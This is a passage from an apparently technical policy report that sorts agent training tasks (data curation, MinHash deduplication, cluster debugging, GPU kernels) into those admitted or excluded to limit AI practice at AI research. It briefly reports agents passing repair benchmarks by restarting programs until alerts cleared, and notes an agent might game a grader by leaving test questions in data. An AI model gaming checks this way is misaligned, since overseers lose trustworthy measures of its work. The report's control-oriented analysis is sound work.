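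A much better test, and an easy one, would be to run *MLExpert* on PostTrainBench, since nobody seems to have published its score there. *MLExpert* and the larger RSI-Dojo agent both started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but *MLExpert* practised mainly on Kaggle tasks and the RSI-Dojo agent on post-training. If *MLExpert* scored close to the RSI-Dojo agent's 29.95, Kaggle practice would look nearly as good a preparation for post-training as post-training itself. If it stayed near the starting model's 13.08, most of the worry about Kaggle would disappear. One pass through PostTrainBench costs less than $2,000 by the earlier estimate. It wouldn't separate the effect of the Kaggle tasks from that of the rest of *MLExpert*'s training, but it would show whether a proper effect test was worth paying for.

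The most reasonable guess for now is that Kaggle skill predicts post-training skill moderately well across models, because both reflect general ability, but that practice on Kaggle tasks only partly transfers to post-training.

### Rulings

| Kind of task | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Describing data and testing hypotheses | Admit | Admit |
| Classical predictors on tables | Admit | Exclude |
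| Neural networks on images or audio | Admit | Exclude |
| Neural networks on text | Admit only if the sandbox offers no general-purpose language model | Exclude |

Describing data can also involve fitting a model, as with the river trend line, so the broad rule needs an exemption for models that the agent fits to estimate or test something. The exemption should apply only if the task is scored on the reported finding, and a task scored on how well the model predicts new cases should be grouped with the predictive modelling tasks.

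Under the narrow rule, the subject of the data matters more than the method. Suppose a table lists the size, settings and final loss of 50 small language-model training runs, and the agent has to fit a curve and predict the loss of a run a hundred times larger. The method is a simple regression, but frontier developers use such forecasts to plan their largest runs, so the narrow rule should exclude the task. The broad rule should exclude it too, which is another reason to add the narrow rule's list to the broad rule.

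Text is the hardest case because the agent chooses its own method. If the sandbox has no pretrained language model and no way to download one, the pizza task stays close to classical modelling, and the narrow rule can allow it. If the agent can fine-tune a general-purpose language model, the task should go into a disputed group and stay out of training until it passes an effect test. The company would lose little, since agents can practise the same validation habits on tabular and image tasks.

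A few text competitions should be excluded without a test. One of the 12 that Yang and colleagues used asks for a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Developers train such predictors, called reward models, to score a language model's answers during post-training. The agent in that study relied on features such as answer length and got a log loss of 1.081, where lower is better. A submission that does nothing scores 1.096, so the agent had learned almost nothing about language models. A stronger agent would probably fine-tune a language model and so practise a standard step in building a chatbot.

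Under the narrow rule, a company could use SandMLE's method to generate and admit thousands of modelling tasks, so it would need to test their joint effect on held-out tasks that include post-training. If the group failed the test, the company could start by excluding the neural tasks, which are the most likely cause.

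## Data-processing pipelines and the curation of pretraining data

A Kaggle competition comes with its data ready to use, but frontier developers have to build their own datasets, largely from web pages. Much of the software for this is ordinary data engineering. The narrow rule excludes such work on pretraining text, while the broad rule, taken literally, admits most of it.

### From web crawl to training text

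Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *FLUX* (2026), which introduces its own pipeline, describes existing pipelines as largely alike in their core design. The table lists the usual steps, each with an ordinary task that needs much the same code.

| Step | What the program does | Ordinary task with similar code |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Takes the main text from a page and drops menus and adverts | Indexing pages for a search engine |
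| Language detection | Identifies each page's language and keeps the wanted ones | Passing customers' emails to staff who can read them |
| Deduplication | Keeps one copy of each document | Record linkage, such as finding patients whom a hospital registered twice |
| Removal of repeated passages | Cuts text that recurs across many pages | Log processing, such as collapsing a message that a server repeats thousands of times |
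| Quality filtering | Drops gibberish, adverts and pages with little content | Spam filtering |
| Removal of test data | Drops documents that contain benchmark questions | Checking essays for plagiarism |
| Mixing | Sets how much text comes from each source | Drawing a survey sample with a fixed share from each region |

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly published language model, gives counts for most of these steps. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for web address, length, odd symbols, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Cutting repeated passages then shortened the text by 14% but removed few whole documents. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies earlier in the process, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

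A pipeline's settings show its purpose more clearly than its code does. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing a widely used set of quality filters on the web pages about mathematics, code and science that the company had selected for training. The filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the text in each subject, which someone cleaning web pages for a search engine would have little reason to find out.

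Mixing varies most from task to task. If the instruction gives the proportions, the agent only has to draw a sample. To find good proportions, the Olmo 3 developers trained many tiny language models (30 million parameters each) on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicted performance from the mixture, and used it to search for the best mixture. An agent that did the same would be doing language model research, and both rules should exclude the task.

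### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Suppose two websites carry the same 184-word news report, but an editor at one site has replaced four widely spaced words. A program splits each version into 180 overlapping runs of five words. Each replaced word affects five runs, so the versions share 160 runs and each has 20 of its own. Their Jaccard similarity s is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs across both versions, which is 160/200 = 0.8.

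Comparing every pair of documents like this would take far too long, because 12.8 billion documents form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, can pick out the pairs worth comparing.

1. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program keeps only the smallest number from each document.
2. Each of the 200 distinct runs is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents get the same minimum only if that run is one of the 160 they share, so the chance of a match is 160/200, which is s.
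3. The program repeats this with 100 different hash functions, so each document gets a signature of 100 numbers.
4. The program divides each signature into b = 20 bands of r = 5 numbers. It compares two documents only if all five numbers match in at least one band.

The chance that a given band matches is sʳ, so the chance that no band matches is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The program therefore compares the pair with probability

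1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

For the news report, sʳ = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 and the probability is about 0.9996. For two documents with a similarity of 0.4, the probability is about 0.19. Comparing such dissimilar pairs wastes some time, but it doesn't cause wrong deletions if the program then checks the actual texts.

Developers choose b and r to suit their data. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, used 14 bands of 8.

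| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.92 |

The second setting leads to far fewer needless comparisons, but misses about 8% of pairs as similar as the two news reports.

The program then checks the pairs it has found. The Olmo 3 developers calculated the exact similarity and kept the most recently crawled copy. Reflection AI counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and usually kept the copy that came from the preferred source or was of higher quality.

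MinHash is the same algorithm whatever the text is for. The search engine AltaVista was the first to use it, to keep duplicate pages out of its results. A supplier could replace the pretraining text in an environment with a newspaper archive and keep the same agent program and grader.

As worded, the narrow rule excludes the pretraining version and admits the archive version. This distinction achieves nothing, because an agent learns the same skill from either version. Excluding both would be consistent, but would deprive the agent of a skill that search companies, archives and hospitals need. The better ruling is to admit both, as long as the grader checks only the deduplication, and to accept that the separability premise fails here.

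### Two graders for the same pipeline

Suppose the agent must clean ten million web pages, including 50,000 near-copies that the task's author planted. One grader could count the planted copies the agent removed and the unique pages it deleted by mistake, and measure the running time. Another could train a small language model on the remaining text and score that model on a set of questions.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for human researchers built around the second kind of grader. The benchmark supplies a pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl. Participants filter the pool or mix in other sources, then train a model by a fixed recipe and test it on 53 tasks. Because the recipe is fixed, differences in score come mainly from the data.

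At the smallest of the five scales, the model has 412 million parameters and takes 26 hours of H100 time to train, which would cost about $65 to $78 at the rental prices used earlier. Eight attempts at a task, enough for one GRPO comparison, would cost around $520 to $620. Models this small still help predict how well larger ones will score, since across ten ways of curating data, their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with about 7 billion parameters.

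The second grader makes the task count as machine learning engineering because the score now rises when a language model gets better, which is the reward test's criterion. The agent learns to remove every copy quickly under the first grader, but under the second it may learn that some copies are worth having. After removing duplicates, the Olmo 3 developers put up to seven copies of the best pages into the training data and Reflection AI settled on about two, both of which the first grader would penalise.

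The second grader would probably lead the agent to abandon deduplication. Li and colleagues found that two different deduplication methods gave scores within 0.2 points of each other on their main measure, while changing the examples of good text used to train a quality filter made a difference of more than six points. An agent rewarded for the resulting model's performance would therefore do better to experiment with the choice of training data, which is practice at AI research.

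This grader also needs protection against cheating, since an agent might raise the score by leaving test questions in the text. Reflection AI removes a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. A 60-token question has 48 such sequences, so a document would be removed if it contained 15 of them, and a single copied passage of 27 tokens is enough to reach that number. Used alone, this check is a plagiarism detector, and a task to write one should be admitted under both rules.

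A reviewer who applies the broad rule literally would admit a data-curation task in which the grader trains the model, because the agent itself may never fit, tune or evaluate one. To close this loophole, the rule should count any training or evaluation that the environment does with the agent's data.

### Agents that select or create training data

Several projects from 2026 assign agents the data work in a full post-training task and keep the training method fixed. They differ in whether the agent selects data from a given pool, writes it, or searches for it.

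*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Curation-Bench, in which agents select training data from a pool. In the main task, the agent chooses 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The agent writes a selection program, submits the selected examples, sees the trained model's scores on eight benchmarks, and revises the program, for a total of ten rounds. The selected examples are checked for overlap with the test questions before each training run.

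| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples | 31.9 |
| 10,000 chosen by the better of two published methods designed for this kind of data | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The agent got 59% of the full improvement from 1.5% of the data, compared with 37% for a random selection. In a smaller experiment on pretraining a model that matches images with captions, the agent's selection scored 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best existing filter and 0.134 for all the data.

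However, the agents mostly adjusted how many examples they took from each source. Only 27% of Claude Code's rounds tried a new kind of method. When Kang and colleagues required the agent to adapt a published method in each round, that share rose to 67%. The best selection then scored 34.9, slightly above the 34.5 that a published method achieved with ten times as many examples.

In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents create the training examples. Each agent studies a fixed model's failures, produces examples with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, and submits them to a shared training service. Each run is limited to 16 hours and $500 of training. The table shows scores for the untrained base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, and for the models trained on data from the weakest and strongest of four agents.

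| Target | Untrained | Weakest agent | Strongest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

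In 14 of the 24 combinations of agent and target, a later attempt beat the first valid one. But agents were poor at knowing when to stop. In 23 combinations they continued after their best attempt, and in 18 of these their last attempt was worse than their best. Each combination had only one full run, and agents picked their best model on the same tasks that produced the final score, so small differences in the table mean little.

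Meng and colleagues also had an agent based on Kimi K2.6 write training data for Kimi K2.6 itself. Over several attempts, the trained model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 8% to 21%, but the untrained model scored 33%. They suggest that the model was already too capable for this agent to improve. The data may not fully explain the lower scores, because a version trained for one step on a single tiny example, which should have changed almost nothing, scored only 22%.

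The third approach is to let agents look for data. In *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents alternate between searching the web for datasets and cleaning, combining and testing what they find. A shared memory records what worked. With GLM-5 as the agents' model and a limit of 12 hours per task, the system raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average over the seven PostTrainBench targets from 8.47 to 31.17, compared with 46.91 for the official post-trained version. These are plain averages for one base model, so they aren't comparable with the weighted scores given earlier. On MLE-bench Lite, where the agents changed the data but not the training code, the medal rate rose from 35.91% to 68.18%.

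*DataMaster* therefore applies much the same operations to Kaggle competitions, most of which the narrow rule admits, and to language models, which it excludes. These operations are also everyday data work. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) divides data preparation into cleaning data, merging sources and discovering relevant datasets, all of which companies need for their sales and stock records. A rule that excluded these operations would also exclude a great deal of office work, so the rule has to depend on what the score rewards.

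None of these three projects trained its agents, so they don't show whether practice on sales records or Kaggle data would make an agent better at choosing data for a language model. Agents in these projects already run the loop reliably but are weaker at deciding what to try next and when to stop, so practice would help most with those decisions. Reinforcement learning on these benchmarks would provide that practice, which is a strong reason to exclude the benchmarks under both rules.

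### Classifiers that filter documents by quality

The hardest case is a task in which the agent trains a small classifier to decide which documents are good enough for pretraining, because the same program could filter spam if someone changed the labels. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of filter, and the best was fastText, a simple, fast text classifier. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages, and kept the 10% of pages it rated highest.

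The labels matter more than the program. The resulting language model scored 35.7 on the main measure when the examples of good text were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use, so an agent would need to experiment on language models to learn which labels work.

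The broad rule excludes the task because the agent fits a learned model. The rule is over-inclusive, since it excludes training a spam filter for the same reason. It still allows a pipeline in which the agent only runs a ready-made classifier, for example to detect languages.

The narrow rule should exclude the task if the agent chooses the labels or if the grader trains a language model on the selected text. The case is less clear if the task supplies the labels and scores the classifier only on how well it predicts the labels of new documents, because no language model gets trained and the agent practises much the same skills as in spam filtering.

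A classifier's agreement with good labels can stand in for the performance of a model trained on the text it selects. Reflection AI had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained a classifier on the labels. It then compared several classifiers by their agreement with labels of this kind and by training language models on the text they preferred. The classifiers ranked in the same order on both measures. The company's own classifier came first, and training on text chosen by the older DataComp-LM classifier would have needed about 1.35 times as much computation to do equally well. The company compared only a few classifiers, so this is limited evidence that agreement with labels is a reliable substitute for training a model. Still, it is enough to justify excluding tasks whose labels describe a document's value for training language models, since the agent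 can learn the general skill by building spam classifiers instead.

| Task | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extract text, remove duplicates or find copied test questions, scored on accuracy and speed | Admit | Admit |
| Train a spam filter on supplied labels | Admit | Exclude |
| Train a classifier to select pretraining text | Exclude | Exclude |
| Select or write data for a language model, scored by training the model | Exclude | Exclude |

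The second and third rows differ only in what the labels mean, and a supplier could obscure the difference by calling the good documents "informative". Staff should ask how the supplier produced the labels. If the labels came from experiments on language models, or from a prompt to identify documents useful for training one, the task belongs in the third row, whatever the supplier calls it.

Some classifiers are language models themselves. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models to rate documents on qualities such as factual accuracy and information density. Under the narrow rule, a task that involves training such a classifier should wait for an effect test, even if it uses ordinary spam labels. The same applies to the pizza task when the agent can fine-tune a language model.

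## Debugging distributed systems and training clusters

Once the training text is ready, a developer has to keep thousands of processors working on it together for weeks. Much of this work resembles what engineers do for banks, websites and weather services. As worded, the narrow rule excludes all of this work when it is done on a language model's cluster. Anthropic also named distributed training infrastructure in its limit on Fable 5.

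### What goes wrong, and how often

At each training step, every GPU does its share of the calculation. The GPUs then combine their results through collective operations, which every process in a group must join, so one faulty GPU can hold up all the others. The main faults have counterparts in other large systems.

| Fault | In a training run | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled collective operation | One process fails to join a sum and the rest wait | A database transaction that can't finish because one server hasn't confirmed it |
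| Slow machine | One GPU overheats, so the others wait for it at every step | A web search that queries a hundred servers and waits for the slowest |
| Silent data corruption | A defective GPU returns a wrong number and no error | A disk that returns altered records, which a database detects with checksums |
| Failed checkpoint | After a crash, the saved copy of the model won't load | A supercomputer simulation whose restart file is incomplete |
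| Network fault | A link drops briefly and a transfer never finishes | A web shop that loses its connection to the payment service |

The best-documented large run is Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *Enhancing Cluster Resilience* (2024). Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Six of the interruptions came from silent data corruption, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which also cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini's training.

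Failure rates vary a lot between clusters. *Mycroft* (2025) cites one failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance.

Counts of interruptions also leave out machines that slow down without stopping. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had such slowdowns and finished about 35% late on average. In another study it cites, slow processes affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours, mostly because of unevenly divided work rather than faulty hardware.

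Even if a checkpoint file is intact, loading it can fail when every copy of a model fetches it from cloud storage at once, because the storage service may start refusing requests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team behind the Laguna language models avoids this by having one copy fetch the file and pass it to the others. Web engineers face the same problem when thousands of users reconnect after an outage.

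### One process skips a sum

Suppose eight processes simulate the weather, each covering one strip of a map, and communicate through MPI (Message Passing Interface), the usual standard on supercomputers. At each time step, the program totals the rainfall with an operation that takes a number from every process and returns the sum to all of them. To save time, a programmer made each process join the sum only if its strip has rain. At step 4,120, process 5's strip is dry, so it skips the sum and goes on to exchange border values with its neighbours. The other seven processes are still waiting for its number, and its neighbours will never send the border values it needs.

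An engineer could find the fault as follows.

1. The log contains no error. All eight processes report starting step 4,120 and none reports finishing it. The processors still look busy, because a waiting MPI process usually keeps checking for messages.
2. The engineer attaches a debugger to each process and prints its stack trace, the chain of functions it is currently inside. Seven processes are in the rainfall sum, and process 5 is in the border exchange.
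3. In the code, the sum comes before the exchange, so process 5 must have skipped it. The condition about rain is the only way to do that, and the debugger confirms that the strip's rainfall is zero.
4. The engineer removes the condition, so that a dry strip contributes zero, then restarts from the last checkpoint and checks that the simulation gets past step 4,120.

Suppose eight GPUs train a language model. Each holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and they communicate through NCCL, Nvidia's library for collective operations. To report progress, the program sums the model's loss (its prediction error) on computer code, but a GPU's process joins the sum only if its batch of text contains code. Process 5's batch contains none, so it skips the sum. *Flight Recorder*, an article from the developers of PyTorch, the most widely used training library, describes a similar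 real case at Meta, where processes in a recommendation system skipped the sum of a metric when their data met certain conditions.

1. After ten minutes, PyTorch's watchdog stops the job and logs a timeout. The message gives the operation's type, size and sequence number, for example number 8,241, a sum of one value. The process that reports the timeout first is rarely the one at fault.
2. Stack traces taken now may mislead. A CPU only queues each operation for its GPU and then carries on, so all eight CPUs may have reached the same later line, where they wait for their GPUs. The engineer instead uses Flight Recorder, a log in which each process records its recent collective operations and the code that queued them, and lines up the eight logs by sequence number.

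| Process | Operation 8,241 | Queued by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4, 6 and 7 | Sum of 1 number | The progress report |
| 5 | Sum of 25 million numbers | The model update |

3. Process 5 has already moved on to the next operation, so it skipped the progress report. The engineer finds the condition in the code and confirms that the batch had no computer code in it.
4. The repair is the same as in the weather simulation: every process joins the sum, and one with nothing to report contributes zero.

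Most stalls seem to have causes of this ordinary kind. At Meta, more than 60% of these timeouts started with the CPU program, for example because a process ran out of data early or mishandled an error, and 20 to 30% came from the network or hardware. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in clusters run by the Chinese company Ant Group. In about 71% of stalls, a process had missed an operation or performed a different one from the rest, and hardware faults caused the other 29%. Hardware caused a larger share in the Llama 3 figures, but those cover every kind of interruption.

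### What is particular to training

In both versions of the example, the engineer compares the processes, finds the one that differs and traces the difference to a condition in the code. Gu and colleagues describe a tool, ParaStack, that detects stalls in MPI programs by sampling stack traces, much as the engineer does.

This doesn't work if the network fails after every process has joined, because all the stack traces then look the same. *Flare* (2025) handles these cases by inspecting the communication program while it is stuck on the GPU. CCL-D, built by Gu and colleagues, counts the messages each GPU has sent and received. On a 4,000-GPU cluster, it located the affected GPU within six minutes. An agent with a tool like this needs to know less about GPU communication.

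Parallelism layouts are harder. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so developers split it across several, and each GPU belongs to several groups. Suppose GPUs 0 and 1 share one copy of the model, as do 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. Each pair exchanges results throughout the calculation. At the end of a step, the even-numbered GPUs combine their updates, and the odd-numbered ones do the same. If GPU 5 gets stuck loading data, GPU 4 waits for it, and GPUs 0, 2 and 6 then wait for GPU 4. An engineer who looked only at the even-numbered group would blame GPU 4, which is working properly. Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes software that uses the dependencies between groups to find the first stalled operation. Large simulations also have overlapping groups, but an engineer who knows how language models are split can tell much faster which group should have acted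 first.

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the model's error, and the job usually keeps running. The cause may be a strange batch of text, a learning rate that is too high, or a defective GPU. An engineer can narrow it down by going back to a checkpoint and repeating the same steps on other machines. If the spike disappears, the hardware is the most likely cause. If it returns, the engineer has to decide whether to skip the data, change the settings, or wait for the model to recover. Experience running a database does not prepare an engineer for that decision.

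Low numerical precision can cause similar trouble. To save time and memory, developers do much of the calculation with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 gives 256, because the next number it can represent is 258. A long sum of small updates can therefore stop growing without triggering an error message. Climate modellers also worry about rounding, but they usually work at higher precision and can check some results against physical laws, such as the conservation of energy. Engineers have no such law for a language model, so they have to judge from experience whether its loss looks right.

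Ordinary checks catch some silent faults. The Laguna developers compare hashes, short fingerprints that should match when the underlying data matches. These checks mainly catch defective GPUs, but they also exposed bugs in the training program, including copies of the model diverging.

### Benchmarks for operating and repairing systems

Most agent benchmarks for this work use web services that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. AIOpsLab splits each incident into detection, location, diagnosis and repair, and scores the four separately. ITBench covers a wider range of IT work. Artificial Analysis and IBM released a newer version, *ITBench-AA*, in May 2026, and frontier models at the time scored below 50% on its incident-diagnosis tasks.

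In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) criticise both older benchmarks as too simple. An agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems just by restarting programs until the alert cleared, which would be a bad habit to reinforce in training. SREGym has 90 problems on live systems, with faults in applications, operating systems and hardware. A program checks whether the service has recovered, and a language model grades the agent's diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions.

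Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best on SREGym, getting both diagnosis and repair right in 60.7% of runs. This fell to 53.7% when the benchmark added harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. Its rate was 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks, but 28.2% on kinds of failure new to SREGym. In one new problem, a disk returned intermittent read errors, but the agents blamed the application every time and never suggested checking the disk.

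In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent handles a continuous stream of faults. About sixty arrive over an hour, with around six active at once, and the agent gets a turn every two minutes. For each fault, it earns a third of the credit for linking the right alerts, a third for then finding the cause, and a third for then repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The agents used Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna and spent less than $8 per run, so stronger models would probably do better.

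A correct diagnosis can rest on weak evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded faults from two web applications. Models found the cause in at most 78% of cases for one application and 68% for the other. But in about 30% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it.

Training clusters get much less attention. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) finds that researchers have tested agents' diagnoses on real incidents in AI clusters, but not their repairs. TSGuard, one of the systems it describes, builds its knowledge from engineers' records of past incidents. The 2024 paper *Enhancing Cluster Resilience* includes an early benchmark of AI-cluster problems. Checkpointing and the handling of slow machines remain largely unexplored.

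Companies report promising results from using agents to diagnose problems in their own clusters. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that agents cut average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes in early trials, although engineers still confirm the cause. At @Scale, an engineering conference, Meta's staff reported strong early results from using agents to diagnose NCCL timeouts, which can take experts hours.

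Both of the newest live benchmarks could become training environments. Clark and colleagues plan to turn SREGym into one, and Tian and colleagues suggest using their own benchmark's scores as rewards.

### Which skill limits AI development

The Llama 3 run spent at least 90% of its time on useful training, so removing every interruption would have added at most 11% more training on the same machines. Faster machines or better use of them could have added more, but that is a different kind of work from repair.

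Interruptions become a bigger problem as training runs grow. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra. At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, a run that size would stop about every half hour. Llama 3's interruptions lasted at most about 19 minutes each on average, and with interruptions that long, the larger run would lose more than half its time. OpenAI must therefore have more reliable hardware or much faster recovery. Some recovery already needs no person or agent. For example, the Laguna developers' system detects stalls and lost machines, replaces the machines and resumes from the latest checkpoint.

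When agents debug stalls, crashes and network faults, they seem to be limited more by general diagnostic skill than by knowledge of training. That knowledge is largely written down. For example, PyTorch has published the causes and symptoms of timeouts, and a company can put such a guide in an agent's scaffold. Agents in SREGym make more general mistakes. They settle on the first plausible anomaly and fail to connect hardware faults with their effects on the application. An agent that learned to avoid these mistakes on web services would probably be much more useful on a training cluster too.

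Lack of knowledge about model training is more likely to limit debugging of loss spikes and precision errors, because the engineer has to know how a healthy run behaves. A mistake can waste weeks of computation. Excluding practice at these problems would keep an agent from learning something that work on databases doesn't teach.

Nobody seems to have tested whether practice on web services improves an agent's performance on training clusters. Claude Code's poor results on SREGym's new failures are a reason not to assume it does, since they show that an agent can be good at familiar incidents and weak at others on the same kind of system. The exclusion might therefore achieve more than the stalled sum suggests. But extending it to all distributed systems would be a serious mistake, because hospitals, banks and websites need agents that can repair their services.

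### Rulings

| Kind of task | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a web service, database or MPI simulation | Admit | Admit |
| Repair a stalled training job in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model | Admit | Exclude |
| Repair a stall in a language model split across GPUs | Exclude | Exclude |
| Find the cause of a language model's loss spike or precision error | Exclude | Exclude |
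| Choose how to split a language model across GPUs, scored on training speed | Exclude | Exclude |

The second row no longer fits the narrow rule's wording when the model is a language model. The same fault could occur when a hospital trains a model on tumour scans with eight GPUs, and the logs, library and repair would be identical. As with deduplication, excluding only one version achieves nothing. Admitting both does little harm, because the agent can learn most of the skill from the MPI version and read the rest in PyTorch's guide.

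The broad rule excludes both versions because the agent has to run the training job to check its repair, which involves fitting a model. A reviewer who applied the rule literally would admit a task in which the agent only read recorded logs and named the cause. Adding the narrow rule's list would exclude that task too if it involved a language model split across GPUs.

The second row's grader should check only that the job runs again and gives the same results as a correct program. If it also rewarded faster training or a lower loss, the agent could raise its score by changing the layout or the learning rate. The task would then belong in the rows below if the model being trained is a language model.

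## Compilers and GPU kernels

Once a cluster runs reliably, training speed depends largely on the code each GPU executes. A compiler translates the programs people write into processor instructions, while a kernel is code that performs a single operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. As worded, the narrow rule excludes work on compilers and kernels that are part of a language model's training software. The broad rule, taken literally, admits most of this work, because an agent can time a kernel on random numbers without fitting or evaluating a model.

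### From a parser to a machine learning compiler

The table starts with the task furthest from AI.

| Task | What the agent's code does | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parser for a new language | Turns text such as a + b × c into a tree that shows which operation comes first | None in particular |
| Register allocation | Decides which values stay in the processor's few fastest storage slots | Every compiled program needs it, including GPU kernels |
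| Loop optimisation | Reorders loops so that a program reuses data while it is in fast memory | Matrix kernels rely on the same idea |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel | Multiplies two tables of numbers | Most of a language model's arithmetic, and much of the arithmetic in some simulations |
| Attention kernel | Works out how much each earlier word should influence the next | Transformers, the kind of network behind language models |
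| Compiler for machine learning programs | Turns a model's description into fast kernels, often by merging several operations into one | Speeds up every model it compiles |

Anthropic has used both compiler and kernel tasks to test AI research ability. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 passed 85.3% of the complex tests in a task called Novel Compiler, compared with 65.83% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic equates a score of 90% with 40 hours of human work. In the kernel task, Mythos 5 made a program 431 times as fast, exceeding the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tests because recent models had exceeded the highest human baselines on many of them.

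A compiler test is a reasonable sign of general engineering ability, but that doesn't make compiler work machine learning engineering. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) mentions that a team of Opus 4.6 agents built a compiler for C, a language used in operating systems and car electronics. The first three tasks in the table belong to ordinary projects like that one.

### One matrix multiplication

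Matrix multiplication is the hard case. Take two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each of the 16.8 million entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes

2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations.

Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 60 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic takes about 2.3 milliseconds. The chip can read roughly 3 terabytes per second from its main memory.

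The simplest kernel calculates each entry separately. For each one, it reads a row of A and a column of B, or 8,192 numbers of 4 bytes each. Calculating the whole result this way requires reading 550 gigabytes, although the two matrices together take up only 134 megabytes. These reads take about 183 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle almost 99% of the time. In practice, the GPU's caches supply some of the repeated reads, which reduces the idle time.

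Tiling removes most of the repetition.

1. The kernel divides the result into 1,024 square tiles of 128 × 128 entries and gives each tile to a group of threads.
2. The group copies a thin slice of the 128 rows and 128 columns it needs into fast memory on the chip.
3. It uses each copied number 128 times, adds the products to running totals, and fetches the next slice.
4. After the last slice, it writes the finished tile to main memory.

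The amount of data read falls by a factor of 128, to 4.3 gigabytes, which takes 1.4 milliseconds to read. If the kernel fetches each slice while still working on the previous one, the whole multiplication takes about 2.3 milliseconds, which is 80 times as fast as the simplest version.

Different hardware can change this balance. Nvidia's GPUs also have Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the speedup at up to eightfold for 32-bit matrices, with slightly reduced precision. At that rate, the arithmetic would take only 0.3 milliseconds, and memory would again be the bottleneck. A programmer would have to increase data reuse, for example with larger tiles, and might have to do so again for the next chip.

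The kernel works the same way whatever the numbers represent. Matrix A could hold 4,096 words of text, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and B the weights of one layer of a language model. Both could instead hold blocks of the equations that an engineering program solves to find how a bridge bends under load. The same compiled file works in both cases. Language models often use lower precision than simulations do, but precision doesn't reliably distinguish the tasks. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 32-bit and 16-bit versions of all 50 tasks, including the scientific ones.

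An attention kernel applies tiling to a more specialised calculation, two matrix multiplications with a normalising step between them. For a text of 32,768 words, the intermediate table has about a billion entries, which at 16 bits each would fill 2.1 gigabytes for each of the model's many attention heads. The FlashAttention kernels work through this table in tiles and never write all of it to main memory.

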